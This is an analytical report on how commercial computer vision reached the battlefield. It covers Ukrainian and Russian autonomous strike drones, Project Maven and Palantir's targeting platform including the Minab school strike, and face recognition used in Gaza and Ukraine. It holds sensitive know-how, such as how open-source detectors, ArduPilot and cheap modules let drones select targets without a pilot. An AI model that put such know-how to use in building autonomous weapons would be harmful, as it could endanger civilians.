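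Software that chooses a target without a pilot needs little more than a rule for picking one of the detector's boxes, such as the highest-scoring tank. Navigating to the right area without satellite signals is probably harder. Removing the pilot also removes the last person who could notice that the detector had mistaken a tractor for a tank.

The company's main safeguard is a geofence, a boundary on the map outside which the drone will not attack. It is meant to stop the drone from hitting civilians or circling back to the soldier who launched it. It should work well for the soldier as long as the drone's position estimate is accurate. That is harder to guarantee when jamming forces the drone to work out its position from camera images. Its protection of civilians depends on who is inside the boundary. Around an abandoned tree line, a geofence could exclude nearly everyone who needs protection.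 Around a village where people still live, the detector would still have to distinguish a family's van from an army's, and the geofence would not make its mistakes inside the boundary any rarer.

Azhnyuk is impatient with further restrictions. In the Times profile, he warned that too much regulation could prove fatal, because the Russian and Chinese militaries aren't held back in the same way. He told NPR that his drones are no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of artillery shells. That is a fair answer to fears that drones will develop their own goals, but a drone without such goals can still misidentify a target.

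The risk is lower when the target is in the sky. Odd Systems makes the Zerov-8, an interceptor for Shahed drones. The company says its detection module can find them from up to 1 kilometre away in ideal conditions and 300 metres in poor weather. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so there are few civilian aircraft for the software to mistake for a Shahed.

### ZIR and the civilian car

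ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a kit that can add automatic target detection to almost any strike drone. The kit has a digital camera, a small computer and a pre-trained model, in a module about the size of a bar of soap. Fitting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, but an operator can learn the basics in a day.

CSIS reports that the model was trained on "open-source data" but doesn't specify which data. Ukrainian companies also collect training material from social media, so the phrase probably covers public photographs and videos of the war as well as ready-made civilian datasets. The company has not identified the network it started from either. CSIS does name the autopilot, ArduPilot, a free program that also flies civilian drones. With ArduPilot, an operator can upload a mission to find and destroy targets inside a chosen zone, and the drone can carry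 it out without a radio link.

According to CSIS, the target types that the model can identify include infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. A military detector might have a class for civilian cars to avoid confusing them with military targets, since a model that wasn't trained to recognise cars may classify one as an armoured vehicle. The class might also be used to attack them, because both armies use ordinary cars and vans near the front.

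The list alone can't show which reason applies, because that depends on a separate setting that determines which classes the drone may lock on to and whether a person has to confirm each one. A class for civilian cars also doesn't identify the occupants. Soldiers in a borrowed hatchback and a family leaving town in the same model would get the same label, and only other information, such as where the car came from or who got into it, could distinguish them.

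ZIR's reported range is also uncertain. CSIS says the kit can detect a target and lock on from 1 kilometre away, but a Ukrainian developer told reporters in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The lens could account for much of the difference. If a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide, a car 4.5 metres long and 500 metres away covers about 6 pixels through a 90-degree lens. Through a 30-degree lens, it covers about 21 pixels at that distance and about 11 at 1 kilometre. The narrower lens makes distant targets larger in the image but shows much less of the surrounding area, so it is worse for searching.

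CSIS doesn't name a unit that uses ZIR, and the performance figures come from the company. The case is clear evidence of what one Ukrainian firm sells and how it built the product, but weaker evidence of what the kit has done in combat.

### Skydio's route through reconnaissance

Skydio adapted its own technology, so no outside developer had to download it. Its engineers developed a tracker for filming athletes into a deep-learning detection system, which they continue to refine for ordinary and infrared video. The current models probably share little code with the 2014 consumer tracker, but the team brought years of experience in keeping a moving subject in view from a moving drone.

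The first drones that Skydio sent to Ukraine did badly. Its X2 used fixed radio frequencies because Skydio designed it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when the likely enemies did little jamming. Russian jammers cut its links and shortened its range. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellite signals. Its thermal camera can help an operator judge whether someone has recently driven a vehicle or abandoned it.

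Skydio's X10D is a camera drone designed mostly for commercial and public safety customers, but the Ukrainian military also uses it for targeting through Delta, its shared battlefield map. The drone finds and tracks a vehicle, its video goes to other units, and an artillery crew or an attack drone strikes the vehicle. CSIS found that Skydio's drones had significantly improved such combined operations, but it gave no hit rate and relied on interviews with the company.

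### V2U and the missing model name

Nearly everything publicly known about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukrainian officials and recovered wreckage. It is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms, which crews launch from a catapult. Ukraine's military intelligence first noticed it at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

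In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence published a teardown of a new Russian drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which civilian robot makers also buy. The drone probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. The intelligence service said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets on its own.

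Neither the published parts list nor the Long War Journal names the V2U's detection model. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that it isn't clear what the developers trained the drones to attack. The most direct claim about software is in an August 2026 article in the Chinese aviation newspaper 中国航空报, *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”*, which says that AI drones on both sides mainly use lightweight open-source detectors such as YOLO. For the V2U, the article identifies only the chip.

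Other evidence about Russian developers is suggestive at best. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that they often build on foreign open-weight models, but the examples in its summary are language models such as Llama and Qwen, which do a different job from a drone's detector. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation into Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, found that the co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told Russia's defence ministry in 2023 about talks with AI developer Stanislav Ashmanov's team on guidance for FPV drones, which is not evidence of a delivered product. The V2U probably uses an open-source detector, since one would be cheap and good enough, but none of these accounts documents one.

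There is also some doubt about how far the early V2U chose its own targets. The 2025 teardown found a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly the drone over the mobile network, though this doesn't prove that anyone did. The later CSIS study of Russia cites Ukrainian analysis that found none of the communication parts an operator would need. The designers changed the drone over time, so both findings may be right for different batches.

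In the best-known early attack, in May 2025, seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region and dived at a cluster of cars and people near a parcel depot and a market, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who works closely with the military and has examined captured drones. He thought the drones had detected the vehicles and people and selected them as targets on their own. If he was right, the Long War Journal suggests, either the software could not distinguish civilians from soldiers or its makers had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets. Since the V2U carries a modem, a person may also have chosen the village or even the cars.

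The evidence from July 2026 is stronger. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator selected targets in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Early that month, Beskrestnov described a Russian Molniya drone that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, and that had attacked a Ukrainian facility. He had previously seen that arrangement only in the V2U. The timing suggests that he was describing the same attack. A remote pilot could not have chosen the target of a drone with no control antenna, although people still chose where to send it and what its software would look for.

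*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that investigators found a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage with its object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. Investigators can learn much more from readable software than from a parts list. A network's structure often shows which model family it belongs to, and its list of classes can show whether the developers included civilian cars or people. The threshold and the selection rule are just as important, because they would help investigators tell whether the model was badly trained or did what its makers intended.

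### How far has 2026 overtaken the 2025 assessment?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. It argued that drones with machine vision were "not fully AI-enabled" because they could not distinguish targets independently and still relied on people. Other evidence supported its caution. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Both armies were turning to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block.

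The same assessment described one exception, a Russian drone with coloured wings, evidently the V2U, that reportedly found, classified and selected targets without requiring an operator to approve the strike. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these a day. Ukraine alone built about 2 million drones in 2024, or roughly 5,500 a day, so the institute was right that such weapons were a tiny share of the drones in the war.

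Its view of terminal guidance is now out of date. Ukraine's 2024 order for 10,000 AI-enhanced drones covered only about 0.5% of that year's production. By October 2026, The Fourth Law's drone alone was in use with dozens of Ukrainian units. The 中国航空报 article reports that Ukrainian companies' second-generation modules have flown in tens of thousands of combat operations, but gives no source for that number. In the same month, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article on drone autonomy, reported that both sides were using more AI drones and raised the possibility that jamming would stop working. If it does, defenders will have to shoot the drones down, hide from them or deceive their software.

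Independent target selection has also advanced, but less evenly. The later CSIS study concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat, and the Zaporizhzhia attack supports that. In September 2026 Beskrestnov, by then a government adviser, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, reported the remark for RT, a Russian state outlet with an obvious motive to publicise it. But Beskrestnov was conceding a weakness on his own side, and his remark fits The Fourth Law's account of drones whose pilots still choose the target.

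In reports of newer attacks, "autonomous" can refer to several different abilities. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, which adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance alone doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv found and selected their own targets, because a drone can also match the ground below to stored images to reach a building that people chose weeks earlier. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were doing this in the 1980s, long before YOLO existed, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out.

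The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin believes that Russia is using Kyiv as a testing range. He counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones used against the city in 48 hours of daytime attacks, and argues that Russian engineers use such raids to calibrate optical guidance and then check the damage in videos that residents post online. Daylight gives cameras better images, but it also makes drones easier to shoot down. Russia may simply want to frighten people during working hours, and Luzghin lists psychological pressure as another purpose.

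Of the doubts raised in 2025, those about accuracy have held up best. More units use the software, and some drones now attack without a pilot, but public evidence on how often they hit the right target is still mostly companies' claims and early brigade data. Wider use suggests that soldiers find the systems worth having, but the $70 module shows that a system can be useful even if its hit rate is far below the advertised one.

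### Could armed groups do the same?

Every military user in these cases is a national army. Predictions that insurgents, criminal gangs or terrorists will follow are reasonable on grounds of price and availability, which are their main basis. YOLO and ArduPilot are free, and some Russian autonomous systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska. A group that could already build an FPV drone would need someone to fine-tune a detector and connect it to the autopilot, which a competent engineer could easily do.

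The Molniya drone adds some support, since it began as a project of civilian engineers and volunteers at what CSIS calls the "garage" level, and the Russian state financed and mass-produced it after it had proved effective in battle. But those volunteers were supplying an army, which could test their drones at the front and pay for the ones that worked. An armed group in hiding would have fewer chances to test a drone and much less footage for training.

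None of this is evidence that a particular group has fielded such a weapon. A video of militants flying a consumer drone into a building wouldn't prove it either, since a pilot can do that without a perception model.

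## How did commercial image recognition enter the US military's targeting system?

The US military began adopting commercial image recognition nearly five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It did so through contracts with civilian technology firms, whereas Ukrainian companies adapted free software for cheap drones during the war. At first, the US military only wanted help reviewing its own video. Its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch, and some of the footage was never reviewed, according to CSIS.

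Pierson traces attempts to automate image analysis back to the Cold War, and describes the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle because changes in weather, lighting or terrain disrupted it. By 2017 civilian researchers had neural networks that handled such changes better, but the Pentagon had little experience buying or using them.

Project Maven's first task was to detect up to 38 kinds of object in drone video, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. The team had about six months to get a system running, and the military was reportedly using it against Islamic State by December 2017. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, told a technology conference that no ready-made "black box" could do the job, and that the only way to build a system that could was "with commercial partners alongside us".

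### What the first suppliers provided

Google was the best known of those partners. A spokesperson said the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free library of code for building and training neural networks, and an API is a set of commands that lets programmers use such code. The library can't recognise a truck by itself, so someone has to label images and train a network on them.

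Google did some of that work too. In 2018 the digital rights group EFF pointed out that a letter from Google employees implied the company was also supplying machine-learning expertise and engineers. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) are stronger evidence, showing that Google began having images labelled shortly after it signed the contract. In October 2017 it sent raw images and instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which splits large jobs into small tasks for online workers. Some such sites pay as little as $1 an hour. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart, and engineers improved the instructions over the following month.

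Leaked documents show that officials wanted to use the project to select any building on the screen and bring up the people and vehicles connected with it, as well as to save analysts' time.

Clarifai, a startup that sold image recognition to businesses, had a separate contract. Its founder, Matt Zeiler, wrote in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) that the project used the same widely available version of the company's technology as other customers. This is about as direct a route from civilian to military use as there is in the public record. His statement doesn't rule out extra training on drone footage, because customers can train their own models on a standard product.

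SC Magazine reported that the contract was worth $7 million over six months. It was much larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals, according to three people familiar with the project cited in BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. The contract also made the small company a more attractive target for spies. A former employee, Air Force Captain Amy Liu, alleged in a lawsuit that Russian operatives had hacked Clarifai during the project and that the company fired her after she urged it to report the breach. Clarifai disputed several of the published allegations.

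### What the workers knew

A Figure Eight account executive told The Intercept that the people who labelled the images did not know they were working for Google or the military. Most of the firm's customers stayed anonymous. Figure Eight also sold similar labelling to makers of driverless cars, so a worker drawing boxes around vehicles had no reason to suspect a military customer. The executive said he had heard of no ethical concerns from the workers, which would be expected if they had not been told about the project.

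Many Google employees learned of the contract in early 2018 from a post on an internal mailing list. The company told the press that its technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Object detectors do flag images, but the claim of non-offensive use is harder to defend because it leaves out the steps that follow. A person who reviews a flagged vehicle may then propose an attack on it, and The Intercept reported that the software was meant to help analysts choose targets.

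Google also misled employees about the contract's value. Executives said it was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million.

More than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's work on Maven, and several engineers resigned (Pigman, *AI at war*, 2026). By mid-June 2018, Google had announced that it would not renew its part in the project (Axios, *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached*, 2018). It did not cancel the existing contract or promise to give up military work. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a restriction it has since dropped.

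Clarifai's employees had less effect than Google's, and the company continued with Maven. Four former employees told BloombergQuint that Zeiler's lack of candour about the project had damaged morale and trust, and at least two people left over their concerns. Liz O'Sullivan, an employee who objected, told NPR the question was "should we be building this at all?" Clarifai's size probably explains much of the difference, since Google could easily do without a $9 million contract, while Maven was Clarifai's biggest customer by far.

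### Palantir, ECS and the mapping agency

Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching large amounts of data, became Maven's main industry partner. CSIS says that it stepped in shortly after Google left, while Pigman gives the year as 2024. CSIS is probably right. The 2024 date may come from a five-year contract that Palantir won that May. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes the contract as extending Palantir's Maven software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a specialist field. Army units were already using the software in exercises in 2023.

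Palantir's role differs somewhat from Google's earlier one. Google worked on recognising objects in images, while Palantir mainly provides the platform that gathers the results of such models and puts them on a map with other data.

The models come from a wider group of suppliers. The technology company ECS has been a lead contractor on Maven since 2017, before Google left. It brings in other companies, tests their models and makes the models work together. ECS reports delivering more than 1,500 models and validating more than 2,000. It describes the delivered models as both government-owned and commercial off-the-shelf products but doesn't say how many are of each kind, so the total doesn't show how many began in civilian use. The total may also include retrained versions of the same detector, counted separately.

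In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work between two organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took charge of imagery work, including producing computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the Pentagon, paid for licences to Palantir's platform and managed the platform's text functions.

### From a yellow box to a strike order

News reports often use "Maven" for both the programme and one of its platforms, Maven Smart System (MSS). The programme includes the NGA's detection models and much other work. MSS, which Palantir built, is where users see the detections and act on them. ECS, which works on the models, says Maven itself "isn't a tool or interface". ECS has a commercial reason to say so, because Palantir supplies the best-known interface, but CSIS makes the same distinction.

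Suppose a drone films a truck that might be carrying a rocket launcher. One of the programme's detectors finds and labels the truck, and MSS shows it in a yellow box on the user's screen, with other intelligence about the area. At this point the truck is only a detection, and an analyst who thinks the label is wrong can reject it.

If the user thinks the truck is worth attacking, they move it into a targeting workflow. This makes the truck a nominated target, one formally proposed for attack. An algorithm suggests and ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then choose one, order the strike from the same screen and watch the result on video.

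None of these steps is new, but MSS removes the work of carrying information between them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people used to do this work in eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". By September the count was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

CSIS believes that MSS can make targeting faster without making the analysis worse. Cukor's recollection supports this. He said that analysts once spent about 3% of their time on analysis and the other 97% gathering data. If that is roughly right, software that did all the gathering could make the process about 30 times faster without changing the analysis. But this works only if commanders let analysts spend as much time on each target as before. If commanders ask for 30 times as many targets, they need to find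 more analysts or accept less checking.

Large language models have made MSS faster still. The system has used Anthropic's Claude for this, although the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on its use. According to a former NGA technology chief for Maven, language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models. That could help an analyst notice that trucks visit a warehouse every night. It could also make a detector's repeated mistake look like a real pattern, especially if the analyst reads the summary without looking at the images.

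### A thousand targets in a day

People often cite three figures to show what MSS can do, but it's hard to tell how much computer vision contributed to each.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected MSS to 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data sources include radar, intercepted signals and documents as well as cameras, and many of them don't involve a vision model.

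The second figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable, even though the comparison probably favors MSS. An exercise has planned targets and no real civilians, and counting only the people in the cell leaves out those elsewhere who trained the models and prepared the data.

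In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

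The pace was much lower after the first day. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which works out to about 325 a day after the first. One likely reason is that planners had prepared for the first day long in advance. The US military keeps lists of fixed sites in countries it might fight, and it doesn't need an object detector to find a headquarters building that is already listed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets.

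The first-day total is good evidence that MSS can help people plan and order many strikes quickly, but weak evidence about how many targets a vision model found. Nobody has published that number, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on Maven's performance in the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

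Within two weeks, a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault, according to officials quoted by Michigan Public (2026) and in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Central Command received the findings of a further investigation in April. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. The investigation was still unpublished in late October.

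The most consistent finding in the press is that US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility after it had become a school. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame. They thought the site had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they would normally have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It's unclear whether anyone requested one.

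Later reporting by the Los Angeles Times, summarised by The Decoder, revises part of this account. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, years before the war, but the military's systems did not exchange the information and the warning went unseen.

Albergotti's argument that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake has some merit. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Pierson lists detecting such changes among the things that computer vision already does well. But military bases also build walls, so an alert about a new wall would have been useful only if somebody had followed it up. A human analyst raised much the same alert in 2019, and it had no effect.

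Some critics have argued the opposite. Air Force Times mentioned the strike alongside the 2024 figure of roughly 60% for Maven's accuracy. That figure is a good reason to worry about the detectors, but it has little bearing on a building that was already on a target list. Even a model that recognised every tank in Iran could fail to identify what a former naval building is now used for.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Presumably it did these things badly in February, or not at all. If so, the software may have contributed by giving reviewers an old record without any sign that it was old.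 MSS still can't correct the military's official databases, so an analyst who spots an error has to get someone else to fix it.

The Pentagon has not said publicly whether a vision model ever examined recent images of the school, what MSS showed or recommended about the site, or how long the reviewers spent on it. Officials say that MSS does not select targets independently and that commanders decide whether to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in this case too. He may well be right, but it would be more useful to know what information that person saw on screen.

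### The programme after Google

The strike did not slow the adoption of MSS. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the bombing, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that MSS would become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the Pentagon's budget. He also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over oversight of MSS within 30 days.

The Pentagon allocated $16 million to Maven in the 2018 fiscal year and $13.9 million in 2019. For 2027, it has requested $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. These amounts aren't directly comparable, because the early money paid for a small experiment in image recognition and the new request covers command software for the whole military. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but this estimate relies on Palantir's claim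 that the number doubles every six months.

Use of MSS has kept growing since the summer. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November Poland signed a contract to use the platform to support military decisions (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The contract gives Poland five years' access for about $300 million (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*), which is more than Google once hoped to earn from all of Project Maven.

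Google was fairly easy to replace. It finished the first phase of its contract before it left, ECS and Clarifai were already working on the project, and Google's successors could still download TensorFlow for free. Palantir also wanted the work and had been selling to intelligence agencies for years.

The protest may still have slowed the programme. Maven's early detectors were poor, and they might have improved sooner with help from Google, which had some of the best machine-learning engineers in the world. Any delay is impossible to measure. The employees did end Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, and the project became its main targeting platform.

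## How have face recognition products been used to identify people in war and security operations?

Maven's detectors label vehicles and buildings but can't identify individual people. An army or police force looking for a particular person needs an identification model, usually one that recognizes faces. Several companies already sell such models to police forces and shops, and one offers its version free to people sorting their personal photos.

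### How a face becomes a match

Face recognition software represents a face as a list of numbers called an embedding. The software finds the face in an image, rotates and crops it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and passes the crop to a neural network, which produces the embedding. The list often has 512 numbers, none of which has an individual meaning such as "nose length". Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting its weights until photographs of the same person produce more similar lists than photographs of different people do.

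One common measure of similarity is the ordinary geometric distance between the two lists:

Distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Suppose each list had only two numbers. A camera image gives (0.6, 0.8) and a wanted man's photo on file gives (0.8, 0.6), so the distance between them is about 0.28. Another man's photo gives (−0.6, 0.8), which is 1.2 from the camera image. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the software reports the first photo as a match and ignores the second. The distance measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, although a score on a screen is easy to misread as that probability.

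A poor image makes this comparison less reliable. Blur, shadow or a turned head removes some of the detail that distinguishes one face from another, so the wanted man's photo may be 0.7 away and the software misses him. The operator can loosen the threshold to 0.8 to catch him, but then more strangers fall within it. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis by Emelie Andersin, lists poor lighting, movement and awkward angles among the conditions that make false matches more likely. It notes that these conditions are common in Gaza.

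The number of faces on file matters just as much. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one comparison. A search for an unknown person compares the face with everyone in a gallery, the set of photographs on file, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If the false-match rate for one comparison is p and the gallery holds N photographs of other people, then:

Expected false matches = N × p

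Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a false-match rate of one in a million, which sounds excellent, the results are:

| Photographs in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 200 million | 200 | almost 100% |

To keep the chance of a false match to 1% when searching a gallery of 200 million, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 20 billion. These figures are rough because the formula treats every comparison as independent, and comparisons involving relatives or repeated photos of one person are not.

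Many systems show only the closest few results. If the person in the image is in the gallery and the image is good, their own photo will normally come first, and the strangers listed below it do little harm. If the person isn't in the gallery, every result is a stranger, and the top one is whoever looks most like them. That lookalike is more convincing when the gallery is larger.

### Corsight and Google Photos in Gaza

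*Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, The New York Times, March 2024) reported that Israeli military intelligence began a face recognition programme in Gaza in late 2023. The military first used it to search for Israelis whom Hamas had taken hostage on 7 October, then, after the ground offensive began, increasingly to look for people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups. Soldiers entering Gaza received cameras equipped with the technology. Others set up checkpoints on the main roads out of the fighting, which meant that many families could avoid the cameras only by staying in the battle zone.

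Intelligence officers told Frenkel that the programme relied on software from Corsight, a Tel Aviv company that sells it for this purpose. According to DIMSE, a database of Israeli military and security exports, Corsight was founded in 2019 as an offshoot of another Israeli firm, Cortica, whose head of homeland security said that most customers were intelligence agencies and special police units that he could not name. AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, notes that Corsight also promoted its software for shops and city surveillance.

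The company says its software can recognise a face when less than half of it is visible. In Biometric Update's *No watchlist needed to secure public spaces*, its president, Robert Watts, said the software has little difficulty with fairly sharp angles as long as the image has "50 pixels between the ears". A head is roughly 15 centimetres wide, so an image 1,920 pixels across can cover at most about 6 metres at that level of detail. A drone can therefore supply usable images of faces only when its camera zooms in on a few people.

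The officers found that Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and hidden faces, and one said that it produced false positives. They supplemented it with Google Photos, uploading a database of known people and using the service's photo search to identify others. One officer said Google's matching was better than the alternatives even when only a small part of the face was visible. This is one user's impression, not a measured comparison, though the officers had little reason to exaggerate how well a free app worked. They kept Corsight because they could customise it.

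Google replied that Photos is a free consumer product that "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This describes the product accurately, since Photos groups similar faces and leaves the user to type in the names. But the military already had names in a database, which officers used to identify the people whose faces Google's model matched.

Frenkel describes no sale to the military and no request for Google's help, so the military seems to have used Google Photos without the company's knowledge, at least until reporters asked. The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024) quotes a rule against using Photos to promote activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people". A Google spokesperson declined to explain how that rule fitted with making a "hit list", the officers' term for the Hamas members they were looking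 for.

### Wrong faces and wrong lists

Frenkel reported that the programme had picked out hundreds of Palestinians and sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, but she did not say how many errors it made. Even a good model would make some at a busy checkpoint, because the number of comparisons grows with the size of the crowd as well as the number of wanted faces. If 20,000 people walk past a camera that compares each of them with 5,000 wanted faces, the software makes 100 million comparisons, and a false-match rate of one in a million produces about 100 false matches.

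The best-known detention, that of the poet Mosab Abu Toha, had a different cause. On 19 November 2023 he was walking towards Egypt with his family when soldiers at a checkpoint told him to step out of the crowd. He had shown no identification, but half an hour later they called him by his full name. He says they beat and interrogated him over two days, then returned him to Gaza and told him it had been a "mistake".

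The software had matched his face correctly, so a more accurate model would not have prevented his interrogation. Soldiers had been asking prisoners to name Hamas members in their communities, and someone from his town had named him. Officers told Frenkel that his file contained no specific intelligence to support the accusation.

Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers* asked whether the software or "terrified neighbors" had misidentified people in Gaza, and Corsight declined to comment. Both probably made mistakes. Better cameras and stricter thresholds would reduce the software's errors, but reducing the neighbors' errors would require better evidence for putting people on the list.

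Even a correct identification doesn't establish that someone is a lawful target. In the Lieber Institute analysis, Andersin notes that face recognition can identify a person but can't determine whether that person is a civilian, a fighter or a fighter who has surrendered. She worries that matches could feed into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their likelihood of belonging to an armed group and had an error rate of about 10%. The documented outcomes of the face recognition programme are detentions and interrogations, and no public account links a particular air strike to a face match.

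In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported on a third product, Amazon's Rekognition, an image analysis service that businesses rent through the company's cloud. Citing leaked documents and military sources, it said the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for a face recognition project, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. As with Corsight, the aim was to find hostages and suspected militants.

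Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, but the military department that held the photographs reportedly notified Amazon of the upload. If the report is right, Amazon knew that a military customer was sending it millions of faces, even if it couldn't see the individual searches. Rekognition would then be a general commercial service used for military work with its maker's partial knowledge. The Israeli military declined to discuss its contracts.

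Venture capital sources later told AOAV that investors had come to see Corsight as financially troubled, and one said that nobody wanted to be linked to a human rights controversy. Yet the use of its technology in Gaza has evidently not shut the company out of civilian policing. National Herald's *UK facial recognition rollout linked to Israeli tech used in Gaza* reported that Corsight had a part in the 2026 expansion of police face recognition in Britain, which went ahead over objections from Amnesty International.

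### Clearview in Ukraine

Clearview AI, a New York company, makes face recognition software that searches billions of photographs it has collected from the web. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Kyiv offering the software, and Ukraine's defence ministry began using it in March 2022. IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech* reports that the company confirmed that access was free and that the uses included identifying Russian soldiers and the dead. Clearview thus supplied an existing product for use in a war, knowing what the ministry wanted it for. It did not offer the software to Russia.

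Clearview's image database was unusually well suited to the war in Ukraine because it included photos that many young Russian soldiers had posted of themselves on VKontakte, a Russian social network. ChannelNews' *Ukraine Begins Using Clearview AI Facial Recognition In Warfare* reported that more than 2 billion of the 10 billion images Clearview claimed at the time came from VKontakte.

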